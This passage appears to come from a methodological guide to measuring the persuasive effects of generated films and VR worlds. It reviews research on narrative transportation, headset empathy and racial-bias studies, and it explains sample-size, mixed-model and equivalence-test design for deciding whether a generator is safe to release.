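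A steady advantage also doesn't mean that the effects lasted. If a story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20 while a leaflet's fell from 0.26 to 0.06, the story would lead by 0.14 both times even though it had lost half its effect. Oschatz and Marker interpret their result to mean that the effects of both kinds of message faded together.

Some stories have no detectable effect on beliefs. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) tested an episode of *The X-Files* about a global elite's plot to take over America with alien technology. In the first study, 37 Belgians reported their conspiracy beliefs after watching the episode and 41 did so before. Those who had watched it first agreed slightly less with the conspiracy theories, though the difference could have been chance. In the second study, 166 people in Britain read a summary and watched the last eight minutes, and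 beliefs did not differ between those asked before and those asked after.

The combined data were 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it made people more conspiratorial. Participants still enjoyed it, rating it almost 4.8 out of 7 on average in each study. Nera and colleagues suspect that the alien plot made the theory too implausible to persuade anyone. A more believable drama about government surveillance might have a different effect.

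### Does absorption cause the change?

People who feel more transported tend to agree more with a story. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 results from 76 articles. Transportation correlated with attitudes at 0.44, intentions at 0.31 and beliefs at 0.26. Its correlation with critical thoughts was −0.20, which fits the idea that absorbed people argue back less, though the relationship is weak.

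These correlations don't measure the effects of stories, so they can't be compared with the figures from Rahmani and colleagues. The 0.44 for attitudes is also easy to misread, because van Laer and colleagues defined attitude as how favourably people evaluated the story's plot. Someone can love the film about the nurse and still support the charge. *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion*, an earlier analysis by van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels (2012), found a correlation with attitudes of only 0.11. The two analyses selected studies and classified their outcomes differently, and the size of the correlation seems to depend heavily on such choices.

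Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that absorption changes minds. Viewers usually report their absorption after the film, when any persuasion has already happened, and those who agreed with the film from the start may have found it more absorbing. In the first study of the *X-Files* experiment, for example, people who paid closer attention to the episode held stronger conspiracy beliefs (a correlation of 0.35), even though watching it hadn't strengthened those beliefs. More than half of the participants had stated their beliefs before the episode began. Attention is only one component of transportation.

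Green and Brock tried to rule out this explanation by measuring the beliefs of 50 people five to nine weeks before they read the murder story. These earlier beliefs did not significantly predict transportation, and transportation did predict changes in some beliefs. This is better evidence than answers collected only after reading. But with only 50 people, a correlation between earlier beliefs and transportation would have to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weaker one.

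Absorption and persuasion can also share a cause. According to Green and Appel (2024), how deeply people are transported depends on the person and the situation as well as the story. Someone watching a film alone in a quiet room may be both more absorbed and more likely to take in its argument than someone watching on a noisy train. Some people also give high ratings to almost anything, which would raise both their absorption and persuasion scores.

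Researchers often use *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of an effect passes through a response such as transportation. Suppose viewers of the film about the nurse score 0.5 points higher on transportation than readers of its script, and that, among people given the same version, each extra point of transportation is associated with four more points of opposition to the charge. Researchers would then attribute 0.5 × 4 = 2 points of the film's advantage to transportation.

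Random assignment removes confounding only from the first number. Software randomly assigned participants to see the film or read the script, but viewers' absorption was not randomly assigned. If the four-point difference arises because opponents of the charge enjoy the film more, transportation might contribute nothing to it. Adjusting for the rating each participant gave before the film reduces this problem, but doesn't remove the effect of a quiet room or a receptive mood.

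In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, the pooled estimate of this indirect effect is small. Stories increased transportation, but transportation explained only about 0.01 of their initial advantage of roughly 0.14. After a delay, the indirect effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Few of the studies measured transportation, and measurement error tends to make its contribution look smaller than it is. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that absorption explains most of a story's advantage.

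### Changing absorption on purpose

A better test changes how absorbed people are and checks whether their attitudes change too. In Green and Brock's fourth experiment, 258 people read a story under different instructions. The instructions that reduced transportation also reduced agreement with the story. But an instruction that distracts readers from the plot may also make them miss what happens, which could reduce their agreement on its own.

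Isberner and colleagues varied people's expectations of a film rather than their viewing instructions. They randomly assigned 56 people to read a positive or negative review before watching a 23-minute film about a man without arms or legs who becomes a circus star. The positive review praised the acting, suspense and emotional power, and the negative one criticised them. Average transportation was 6.0 out of 7 after the positive review and 5.4 after the negative one.

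The researchers had measured two related beliefs one to two weeks earlier. Belief in controlling one's own life rose by 0.28 points on a six-point scale after the good review and by 0.06 after the bad one. Confidence in handling difficult situations rose by almost the same small amount in both groups. The researchers suggest the four-point confidence scale may have been too coarse to detect a change.

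This is the most useful design for a video tester because everyone sees the same film. It doesn't prove that transportation caused the change, as Isberner and colleagues acknowledge. The good review also made viewers identify more with the main character, and identification and transportation were so closely correlated (0.76) that the researchers couldn't separate their effects. Praise for the film might also have made people more willing to accept its message, however absorbed they were. Several earlier attempts by other researchers either failed to change transportation or changed it without changing beliefs.

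The congestion-charge testers could run a larger version, with reviews that discuss the acting and suspense but not the charge. Some participants would rate the charge after reading a review but before watching the film, which would show whether the review alone changes opinions. If a good review raised transportation by 0.7 points compared with a bad one, and each point caused four points of opposition, viewers who read the good review should end up about 2.8 points more opposed. A difference near zero would suggest that the correlation had another cause.

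A second manipulation would make the test more convincing. The testers could add a few loading pauses to the film for some viewers, which should break their absorption without removing any of the story. The two manipulations may have different side effects, since pauses could irritate viewers and reviews could make the film seem better. If both still changed opposition by about the same amount per point of transportation, transportation would be the more likely explanation.

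### Using the score in a video test

The testers should ask about the congestion charge before they measure absorption, so that questions about the nurse don't influence the main result. Transportation scores are most comparable across the generated film, the human-made film and the script, because all three tell the same story. The gardening film may have no plot or characters, so a low score for it would do little to explain why the other films work. Testing whether a headset makes people more absorbed requires a separate experiment.

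Researchers shouldn't use transportation scores to choose which films to keep after the pilot. A plain film full of facts may change many minds without absorbing anyone, and the *X-Files* episode entertained people without changing their beliefs. A low average score therefore doesn't show that a generator is safe to release.

The score becomes useful once the testers have measured an effect. If the human-made films are both more absorbing and more persuasive than the generated ones, and the review experiment shows that absorption matters, better acting and storytelling would probably make the generated films more persuasive. If both sets are equally absorbing but differ in their effects, the testers should look at the claims and images instead.

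If viewers of a police thriller score high on absorption but their fear of crime doesn't change, the thriller may have had no effect, or it may have changed an attitude the testers didn't ask about. The testers could interview some of those viewers about what they took from the story, then measure the attitudes they mention in a new experiment with a control group.

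## Testing experiences in virtual reality headsets

Everyone who watches the film about the nurse sees the same shots in the same order, and can still see the room around the screen. In a headset version, the viewer could sit in her car, look round at the queue behind, and tap a card to pay the congestion charge. Psychologists have tested experiences like this since at least 2007, mostly to find out whether they make people more sympathetic to disadvantaged groups. Their results suggest that a headset can add to a story's effect. How much it adds depends on what the comparison group sees, and on whether the testers measure feelings, attitudes or actions.

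### What a headset adds

A headset blocks out the room and redraws the scene as the wearer's head turns. With 360-degree video, the wearer can only look around, but in a computer-generated scene they can also lean, walk and handle objects. The software can also give the wearer a virtual body. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, attached trackers to participants' hands, waist and feet. When participants looked down, or into a virtual mirror, they saw a body that moved as they did.

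Film-makers also have less control over what viewers see in a headset. A film can cut to a close-up of the nurse's face as she opens her payslip, but a headset wearer may be looking out of the car window at that moment. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that missed content and the lack of close-ups may explain why headset versions sometimes do no better than ordinary ones.

### Measuring presence and embodiment

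Testers usually measure presence with a questionnaire after the headset comes off. Van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) asked five questions in *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, including how much participants felt they were really inside the environment and how much it surrounded them. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

Embodiment has several parts. In the experiment with the trackers, participants rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Two statements were that the body they saw felt like their own, once when looking down and once in the mirror. Another was that the avatar felt as if it was not them. The researchers combined the three ratings:

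ownership = (looking down + mirror − not me) ÷ 3

A separate statement measured *agency*, the feeling that one's own movements cause the virtual body to move. Someone who steers a game character with a joystick has agency but probably little ownership. Physical likeness is distinct from both. Marini and Casile (2022) found in *I can see my virtual body in a mirror* that White women thought a White avatar looked more like them than a Black avatar did, but their ownership and agency scores for the two avatars did not differ significantly.

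Asking participants directly whether they felt immersed may suggest the feeling to them. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) instead asked participants for their thoughts about the experience so far. Two coders, who did not know which version each person had tried, looked for remarks about feeling immersed or "there". They found such remarks in the responses of 34% of headset users and 5% of people who had read the same story. This method misses anyone who felt present but didn't mention it, so it is better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people felt present.

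A high presence score doesn't mean an experience is persuasive. In an experiment by van Loon and colleagues, the control group walked around a virtual copy of the laboratory they were standing in. They reported more presence than one of the two groups who spent a virtual day as another student, probably because the copy closely matched the real room. A low ownership score can also have more than one cause. When a virtual crowd scowled at White women in White virtual bodies, average ownership was 0.31, compared with between 1.15 and 1.59 in the other conditions. Banakou and colleagues suggest that the women distanced themselves from an unpleasant situation. Asking about ownership before the story begins and again at the end would help testers tell poor tracking from a reaction to events.

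### Becoming homeless in a headset

Herrera and colleagues tested whether becoming homeless in VR changes people more than reading about and imagining it. In the first study, 117 people each spent about 15 minutes on one version of the same story. The main character loses a job, sells possessions to pay the rent, and ends up living in a car. After the police impound the car, the character spends the night on a bus. Headset users had to search the car for their toothbrush, while readers imagined how hard it would be to find.

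The two groups' attitudes towards homeless people were similar straight afterwards, averaging 6.56 on a nine-point scale in the headset group and 6.39 among the readers. Two weeks later, the headset group's average had barely changed (6.54), but the readers' had dropped to 5.98. After eight weeks, the averages were 6.35 and 6.07. Herrera and colleagues concluded that VR produced longer-lasting positive attitudes.

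The pattern over the whole period supports that conclusion better than the final survey does. The gap at eight weeks was 0.28 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance with roughly 60 people in each group. Because nobody measured these attitudes before the story or followed a group that had neither experience, the study can't show how much either version changed anyone's attitude.

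The difference in behaviour was larger. Participants could sign a petition for a housing measure after being reminded that the measure would raise their taxes. In the headset group, 82% signed, compared with 61% of the readers, although both groups reported almost exactly the same support for the measure. The two groups also offered similar amounts to a homeless shelter. Participants learned only at the end of the study that the petition was not real.

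A second study, with 439 people, added a packet of facts about homelessness and a desktop version of the virtual world. Desktop users moved with arrow keys and did the same tasks as headset users, so comparing these two groups comes closer to isolating the headset's effect.

| Version | Mentioned feeling present | Empathy (1 to 7) | Support for the measure (1 to 5) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
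| Facts and statistics | not coded | 4.79 | 3.91 | 75% |
| Written story | 2% | 5.31 | 3.75 | 63% |
| Virtual world on a desktop | 9% | 5.21 | 3.89 | 66% |
| Virtual world in a headset | 30% | 5.16 | 4.18 | 85% |

The headset again produced more signatures than the written story or the desktop version. Its lead over the facts, about ten percentage points, was not statistically significant.

Empathy does not explain the signatures. The headset group felt no more empathy than the readers or the desktop users. People who saw only facts felt the least empathy but signed more often than the readers or the desktop users. Across the study, the correlation between empathy and support for the measure was only 0.03. Evaluators who used empathy as the outcome would have concluded that the headset made no difference.

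One scene, in which a passenger on the bus harasses the main character, may also have had an unintended effect. Headset users afterwards gave slightly more dehumanising ratings of homeless people than desktop users did, though the difference was not conclusive. Herrera and colleagues suspect that harassment feels more personal in a headset.

### Sympathy for one person or for a group

Someone who spends ten minutes as the nurse may feel closer to her without changing their mind about the charge. The experiment by van Loon and colleagues suggests that this can happen. Most of the 180 student participants spent a virtual day as "Steve" or "James", supposedly a student at their own university. They unpacked a suitcase, gave a class a talk about themselves in that role, and exercised in front of a mirror. They then played games for what they believed was real money with a partner, who was either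 the student they had been or the other one.

Participants whose partner was the student they had been in virtual reality tried harder than the control group to see things from his point of view. The experiment detected no such effect when the partner was the other student. A direct comparison of these two groups was inconclusive (p = 0.07), so the experiment only suggests that the effect is limited to one person. Neither group treated its partner more generously than the control group did. When free to divide ten units of money, the control group gave away 3.6 on average and the other groups about 3, a difference that could be due to chance.

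The effect on perspective-taking was larger among people who reported more presence, and close to zero among those whose reported presence was one standard deviation below average. As with transportation, this doesn't prove that presence caused the effect, since students who engaged more with the role may have reported both more presence and more interest in their partner.

The congestion-charge testers should therefore ask separately about the nurse, people who drive to work, and the charge itself. The petition in the homelessness study shows that a personal story can affect support for a policy, but that story was about losing a home and the policy was about housing. One nurse's commute is less directly related to a citywide charge.

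### Embodiment and racial bias

The best-known claims about embodiment come from experiments that put White people in Black virtual bodies. Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, had White women follow a virtual tai chi teacher in one to three ten-minute sessions. They took an implicit association test a week before the first session and a week after the last. Implicit bias against Black people fell more in women given a Black body than in those given a White one. The main comparison involved 60 women, in six groups of ten.

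Other experiments have produced different results. In an earlier one by Groom and colleagues, participants given a Black body for a virtual job interview showed more implicit bias afterwards than those given a White body. *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* reports that embodiment alone did not change implicit bias, even though participants strongly felt that the virtual body was theirs. In *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias* (Kosic, Frisari and colleagues, 2025), 164 Italians went through a simulated immigration interview as asylum seekers. Bias did not change significantly among those with a Black avatar from Burkina Faso, but it increased among those with a White Ukrainian avatar.

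The events in the scene may account for some of this. In the 2020 experiment with the crowd, 92 White women stood in a virtual street in a Black or White body for three minutes while passers-by smiled, ignored them, or scowled and turned away. Among women in a Black body, implicit bias was lowest after the friendly crowd and highest after the hostile one. The hostile crowd seems to have cancelled the reduction, but it did not raise their bias above that of women in White bodies. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* reports that bias fell again in a neutral scene.

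Small technical choices may matter too. Marini and Casile found that being in a Black body reduced bias more than being in a White one only when the scene contained a mirror. They analysed 24 women whose scene had a mirror and 34 whose scene did not. With groups this small, some of the disagreements between experiments could be due to chance.

Nearly all of these findings concern implicit scores. Participants' openly stated attitudes barely changed in the crowd experiment, and Forscher and colleagues found that shifts in implicit scores do not explain changes in behaviour. The experiments are good evidence that the same virtual body can have different effects in different scenes, but weak evidence that wearing it changes how people treat one another.

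### The pooled results

Canet and Marin-Garcia's synthesis combines 85 studies, with a total of 11,746 participants. It covers only headset experiences about people who face hardship, exclusion or stigma. An asterisk marks results the researchers report as not statistically significant.

| Result | Standardised effect (g) |
|---|---|
| 66 studies from earlier syntheses | 0.44 |
| 19 newer studies | 0.36 |
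| Empathy | 0.48 |
| Intentions to help | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | 0.38 |
| Helping behaviour, mostly donations | 0.14 |
| Headset against flat screen | 0.53 |
| Headset against 360-degree video on a screen | 0.28* |
| Headset against text | 0.45* |
| Phone in a cardboard viewer against less immersive versions | 0.15* |
| Students aged 18 to 25 | 0.42 |
| General public | 0.29* |

The attitude effect would be about 9.5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, which is large compared with most of the video effects described earlier. But results vary widely between studies. The researchers estimate that 83% of the variation among the 66 earlier results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a particular virtual world. They also left out theses and conference papers, which may raise the average if studies that find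 no effect are less likely to be published in journals.

The effect depended heavily on the subject. It was 0.56 for experiences about refugees and 0.09 for those about people whom viewers may blame for their own situation, such as people with addictions or without a home. The 0.09 fits the homelessness study, which found little difference in attitudes straight after the story. The synthesis counts only immediate answers, so it leaves out the larger gap that study found two weeks later.

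A headset's advantage over a screen is smaller when the screen viewer can also look around (0.28) than when the viewer watches a fixed film (0.53). The smaller figure is less certain, as it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). The two figures also come largely from different studies, so the gap between them may have other causes. Even so, the 0.28 figure is more relevant to explorable worlds such as Genie 4, whose users already control the camera on an ordinary screen. Putting such a world in a headset may add less than the comparison with a fixed film suggests.

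The result for the general public rests on nine studies, and researchers have tested too few ordinary adults to know whether headsets affect them. The estimate is not far below the one for students, so the result does not show that headsets have no effect.

*Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined 25 studies that compared more and less immersive versions of stories. Immersion greatly increased presence, the feeling of being there, but had only small effects on empathy and persuasion. It had no detectable effect on transportation, or absorption in the story, which only four of the studies measured. A headset may make people feel that they are in the story's setting while distracting them from the story itself.

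Other syntheses disagree about whether headsets have an advantage. *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality* (Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, 2022) found across 39 studies that VR changed social attitudes more than non-immersive versions did, and that embodiment made no difference. *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy* (Martingano, Hererra and Konrath, 2021) found that VR increased empathy no more than reading about people and imagining their experiences. These findings could both be right, since the first concerns attitudes and the second empathy.

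### Which kind of empathy?

Researchers also dispute what kind of empathy VR produces. Emotional empathy is sharing someone's feelings or feeling concern for them, and cognitive empathy is working out how things look from their position. A viewer might have one without the other, for example by feeling sorry for the nurse without understanding why she can't take the bus.

Martingano and colleagues combined 43 studies and found that VR increased emotional but not cognitive empathy. Syntheses by Ventura and colleagues in 2020 and Lee and colleagues in 2024 found the opposite. Canet and Marin-Garcia estimate effects of 0.45 on emotional empathy and 0.20 on cognitive empathy. The cognitive estimate is not statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two estimates.

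The disagreement is largely about which studies and questionnaires to count. Canet and Marin-Garcia point out that Ventura and colleagues had only three studies of cognitive empathy. Lee and colleagues had 16 results, but the questionnaire used most often in those studies was designed for health workers and also covers compassion, so it doesn't measure cognitive empathy alone. Canet and Marin-Garcia themselves excluded the experiment with Steve and James, which found an effect on cognitive empathy, because the characters were presented as attending the participants' own university.

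The dispute may reflect a real difference between emotional and cognitive empathy. Watching a frightened child can move someone within seconds, whereas understanding another person's position may take a longer experience and a convincing virtual body. The existing studies can't settle this because only 12 of the 85 measured cognitive empathy. A developer who wants to know how an experience works should measure both kinds of empathy before release, but neither measure can replace the question about the charge.

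### Matching the versions

To find out what a headset adds to the congestion-charge story, the testers need versions that differ in as little else as possible. They can build one scene in the nurse's car and randomly assign participants to see it in one of these ways:

- in a headset
- on a screen, with a mouse to look around
- on a screen, as a fixed film
- as a script that describes the important sights and sounds

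Another group should wear a headset for an unrelated scene, such as a drive through a garden. If that group watched a gardening film on a screen instead, the testers could mistake the excitement or discomfort of wearing a headset for an effect of the story. The garden drive should involve about as much motion as the drive in the nurse's car, because participants who feel sick in her car may answer every question more negatively.

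The versions should also give participants the same things to do, as the desktop and headset versions of the homelessness story did.

Testers who convert generated footage for a headset should check that the conversion hasn't introduced faults, such as objects at the wrong depth. Otherwise, a weak result might be due to those faults rather than the medium.

### Novelty and motion sickness

Many participants will never have worn a headset. Canet and Marin-Garcia cite studies in which newcomers paid more attention to the technology than to the content, which would make the content less persuasive. Excitement could also make people more favourable to whatever they saw. Either effect may disappear once people are used to headsets, so a test on newcomers could underestimate or overestimate how much the same content would shift the attitudes of experienced users.

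A practice session helps reduce the novelty of VR. Before random assignment, all participants could spend five minutes in an empty virtual room, learning to look around and pick things up. The testers should also record how much VR each person has used, and invite some participants back for several unrelated sessions before they see the story. If the story affects experienced and new users equally, novelty probably isn't important.

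The practice session also lets people who feel sick leave before the groups form. In *The enemy's gaze*, Hasson, Schori-Eyal and colleagues (2019) excluded people who felt unwell, had epileptic episodes or used psychiatric medication, because headsets can cause dizziness and nausea. They also excluded people with high scores for post-traumatic stress or depression, because the virtual scene was distressing. These rules protect participants, but the results then come from a hardier group than the public.

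Some people will still feel sick during the story. The testers should let them stop at once, ask them about the charge if they are willing, and keep them in the group the software assigned them to. Suppose 400 people start the headset version and 60 stop, most of them older drivers who dislike the charge. If the testers left out those 60, the headset group would appear more favourable to the charge than the other groups, even if the scene had changed nobody's mind.

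### Recruiting beyond students

Headset studies are harder to run online than video studies, which partly explains why researchers often rely on students. Herrera and colleagues took their equipment to museums, schools and senior citizen centres and ran sessions in a tent about four metres by two. They recruited 249 of the 439 people in their second study this way, and participants' ages ranged from 15 to 88. These volunteers are still not typical of the public, but they are more varied than students on one campus.

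A developer could also recruit headset owners to take part at home. This sample would resemble the product's first users, who matter most for an early release, but it would be a poor guide to the effect on people who might later try a headset at a school, a shop or a political event. The testers should report the two samples separately because they represent different groups of people.

### Recording a world that changes for each user

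A world generated live differs for every participant. One user might stay with the nurse and hear her explain her rent, while another wanders off to a park. The testers need a record of what each of them saw:

- the pictures and sound as the user received them
- the position and direction of the user's head
- everything the user typed, said or touched
- the system's instructions, including any hidden goal, and each change it made to them
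- the version of the model and its settings

Testers need to record each session, because the same instructions and settings may not produce the same world twice. They also need participants' consent to record and secure storage for the recordings, since voice and movement can identify people.

Judges who don't know how participants answered can mark when each claim or event occurred and whether the participant was facing it. This can show, for instance, that only half the participants saw a payslip. The judges can also identify sessions in which the generator dropped the story or invented a new argument.

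The main comparison should include everyone assigned to the persuasive world, even those who wandered away from the nurse, because those who stayed may already have sympathised with drivers. To learn whether the payslip matters, testers can have the system include it for a random half of users.

A recording can also help measure the effect of being in control. For each person who explores the world on a screen, another person watches a replay of the same session. Both see the same pictures and hear the same words, but only the explorer chose where to go. If the explorers change their minds more than the viewers, being in control probably adds to the persuasive effect. This comparison works better on a flat screen than in a headset, where the replay would follow someone else's head movements and could make the viewer sick.

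### Hostile and commercial worlds

The studies in Canet and Marin-Garcia's synthesis were published by the end of 2024 and tested human-made experiences designed to encourage sympathy. Their average effect can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of a virtual world that promotes hatred. Participants may welcome a message that makes them feel kind but resist one that encourages them to despise someone. Fear might also be easier to produce in a headset than concern. The studies also don't show how well a generated showroom would sell a car.

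Hasson and colleagues filmed a one-minute confrontation in which Israeli soldiers stop a Palestinian couple at a checkpoint, which gives some idea of how a propagandist could use virtual reality. They filmed it in 360 degrees from each side, and 112 Jewish-Israeli students watched one version in a headset. Those who saw it from the couple's position supported compensation more strongly if soldiers shot the couple by mistake, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3 among those who saw it from the soldiers' position. A second study found differences in attitudes five months later, though only 55 of 100 participants returned.

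The researchers interpret this as evidence that seeing the enemy's viewpoint promotes peace. But everyone watched the confrontation from one side or the other, so the soldiers' viewpoint may also have made people harsher. If so, someone could deliberately make viewers harsher by showing them the scene from the soldiers' side.

Well-meant experiences can also backfire. *Disrupting the "empathy machine"* (Sora-Domenjó, 2022) describes an experiment without VR in which students wore blindfolds to learn what blindness is like. Afterwards, they attributed more fear, anger and distress to blind people's daily lives than other students did. They had experienced the shock of suddenly losing their sight rather than the life of someone who has adapted to blindness. A test should therefore look for harm even when the developer describes the product as educational.

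The experiment with the scowling crowd was one study of unpleasant encounters. Another, *The effects of positive and negative intergroup contact in virtual reality* (Tassinari, Aulbach and colleagues, 2024), examined attitudes towards Black people with 53 participants in Finland and 134 in Italy. Studies this small can detect only large effects.

Testers could study hostile virtual worlds with less risk by inventing the group those worlds target. Participants might visit a fictional town where newcomers from a fictional region either help their neighbours or threaten them, while a control group sees an unrelated headset scene. All participants could then rate the newcomers and divide a small bonus between two of the town's residents. The effect on attitudes would probably be larger than for a real minority, because nobody has an existing opinion of an invented group. Testers could still learn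 whether the headset version creates more hostility than the same events on a screen.

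## Setting the sample size and reading the result

Many headset studies had too few participants to detect anything but a large shift in attitudes. The congestion-charge testers can avoid this by working out, before they recruit anyone, how many viewers and films they need. They need enough of both because responses vary from viewer to viewer and from film to film.

### How many viewers

The calculation starts from the smallest effect that the testers want to detect:

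viewers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised effect, and r is the correlation between people's ratings before and after the film. If nobody rates the charge beforehand, r is zero. The 1.96 means that if a film had no effect, only 5% of studies would find a "statistically significant" difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d, which is called its *power*. For 90% power, the testers would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and recruit about a third more people.

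The table gives approximate numbers of viewers per group. The points assume a standard deviation of 25.

| Effect to detect | In points | No earlier rating | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 392 | 294 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,570 | 1,180 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 6,270 | 4,700 | 2,260 |

Comparing the film with the script takes many viewers, because halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number needed. Video's average advantage over a transcript was only about 0.1 in the 2021 experiments, so the testers might want to detect a gap as small as 0.05. Only the film and script groups need to be large enough for that.

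The savings in the last two columns depend on guessing r correctly. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports 464 such correlations from 20 health trials, with an average of 0.50. The two ratings were between a week and two years apart, and correlations were lower when the gap was longer. In a video test, the ratings are only minutes apart. The gains in precision that Jordan and colleagues found in survey experiments imply an r between about 0.72 and 0.85. A value of 0.8 is therefore reasonable for ratings straight after the film, but 0.5 is safer for a follow-up weeks later. If the testers assume 0.8 and recruit 565 viewers per group, but the true value is 0.5, they will have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

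Asking viewers to rate their attitude twice also shrinks the measured effect by about a fifth, so a true effect of 0.1 may appear as 0.08. Detecting an effect of 0.08 takes about 880 viewers per group, which is still fewer than the 1,570 needed without an earlier rating.

The testers should adjust for the earlier rating in a regression rather than subtract it from the later one. Subtraction replaces (1 − r²) in the formula with (2 − 2r), which equals 1 when r is 0.5, so the test would then need as many viewers as it would without the earlier rating.

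If r is uncertain, the testers can estimate it from the first few hundred participants and adjust the target sample size, provided they don't look at which group anyone was in. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) describes how to do this without increasing false alarms. In an HIV trial, the method reduced the required sample by up to a third compared with an analysis that ignored earlier measurements.

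### More viewers cannot replace more films

Suppose the true effects of a generator's films vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the testers pick only four films, they may happen to get four strong ones, and showing those four to a million people won't correct the mistake. When each viewer sees one film, the standard error of the estimated average effect is

√(s² ÷ number of films + 2 × (1 − r²) ÷ viewers per group)

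where s is the standard deviation of the true effects. Extra viewers shrink only the second term. The table assumes that s is 0.1 and r is 0.8.

| Films | 565 viewers per group | 2,260 viewers | 10,000 viewers | Unlimited viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

A study has 80% power to detect an effect 2.8 times its standard error. A study with four films therefore can't reliably detect an average effect below 0.14, however many people watch. A study with 20 films and 565 viewers per group can detect a smaller effect than one with four films and 10,000 viewers. Generating another film costs little, so there is no good reason to save money by using fewer.

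The best evidence on how much persuasive videos vary in their effects comes from American campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The standard deviations of the true effects were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. The 1.4 figure includes a small correction from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

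Although the largest of these is only about 0.03 in standardised units, 0.1 may be reasonable for generated films. The variation was roughly half the average effect, and if that proportion also holds for generated films, those with an average effect of 0.2 would vary by about 0.1. Generated films may also vary more than professionally polished advertisements. The testers can estimate s from their pilot and choose the number of films accordingly.

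### Treating films as a sample

The analysis has to allow for variation between films as well. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) compare the problem to testing a new therapy for depression. Researchers want the result to apply to other patients, but also to other therapists, so they have to treat both as samples. A *mixed model* does this for films by dividing each viewer's rating into parts:

rating after = part predicted by the earlier rating + average effect of the films + this film's difference from that average + everything else about the viewer

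The model estimates how much the films' effects differ and widens the uncertainty around the average to match. Without the third part, the result would apply only to the films in the study. Suppose the effects of a generator's films average zero but vary by 0.1, and the testers show four of the films to 2,260 people. An analysis that ignored this variation would report a significant average effect about half the time, instead of 5%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* warns that ordinary sample-size calculations fail for the same reason.

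*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* reports simulations suggesting that studies in which each person judges a series of pictures or sounds may need more than 100 items to detect smaller effects. Judging that many would tire participants, so the paper proposes giving each person only some of them. A persuasion test is the extreme case of this design, because each viewer should see only one film.

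Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose test materials for internal validity, so that a difference between groups has only one plausible cause, rather than to represent a wider population. This is good advice for comparing a film with its script, where an extra fact in the film could cause the difference. But a release test also needs the randomly drawn films, because it has to predict the effects of films that nobody has made yet.

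### The apparent winner

The best-scoring film in a pilot is ahead partly by luck, and asking viewers for a rating beforehand reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With that rating, about 56 viewers per film and a large control group, the estimate for each of 20 equally persuasive films would have a standard error of 0.08. The highest of 20 chance errors is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top film's estimate would exceed its true effect by about 0.15, or nearly four points.

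If the films really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. The real share is

s² ÷ (s² + standard error²)

If s is 0.1, the share is 0.01 ÷ 0.0164, or 61%. The winner would appear to beat the average film by about 0.24, but its true lead would be about 0.15. If the films varied as little as the campaign advertisements, only 12% of the lead would be real, and the testers would have learned very little about which film was best.

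The retest on new viewers should therefore include the top three or four films, since the film with the largest true effect may not have ranked first. A second study to check the generator's average effect, however, needs new films as well as new people, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends.

Testers need a pilot to search for the most persuasive films because they can't reliably choose them by their features. Hewitt and colleagues tested many theories about what makes political advertisements persuasive, including whether they work better when they are negative, give new facts or include testimonials. They found limited evidence for any of these theories, and what worked in one election often didn't work in the next. In their simulations, a campaign did best by spending over 10% of its media budget on experiments.

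### Why "not significant" does not mean safe

Suppose a small study finds that the generated films shift support by two points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 7. The result is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a shift of seven points. A developer could get a result like this from a very persuasive generator by recruiting too few people. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had only a non-significant result to support the claim.

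An equivalence test, like the one in the chatbot label study, puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Before collecting data, the testers set an effect of concern, and choosing its size is part of the release decision. The test starts by assuming that the generator's effect is at least that large, and the generator passes only if the data contradict this assumption. The testers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the generator's effect and check that the upper end is below the effect of concern. A generator whose true effect was exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. A small study produces a wide interval, so a generator tested in one will rarely pass.

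One limit is enough for the congestion-charge films, because the testers count a shift toward the film's position as positive. A police thriller could make viewers either more or less afraid of crime, so it needs a limit in each direction and has to pass both tests.

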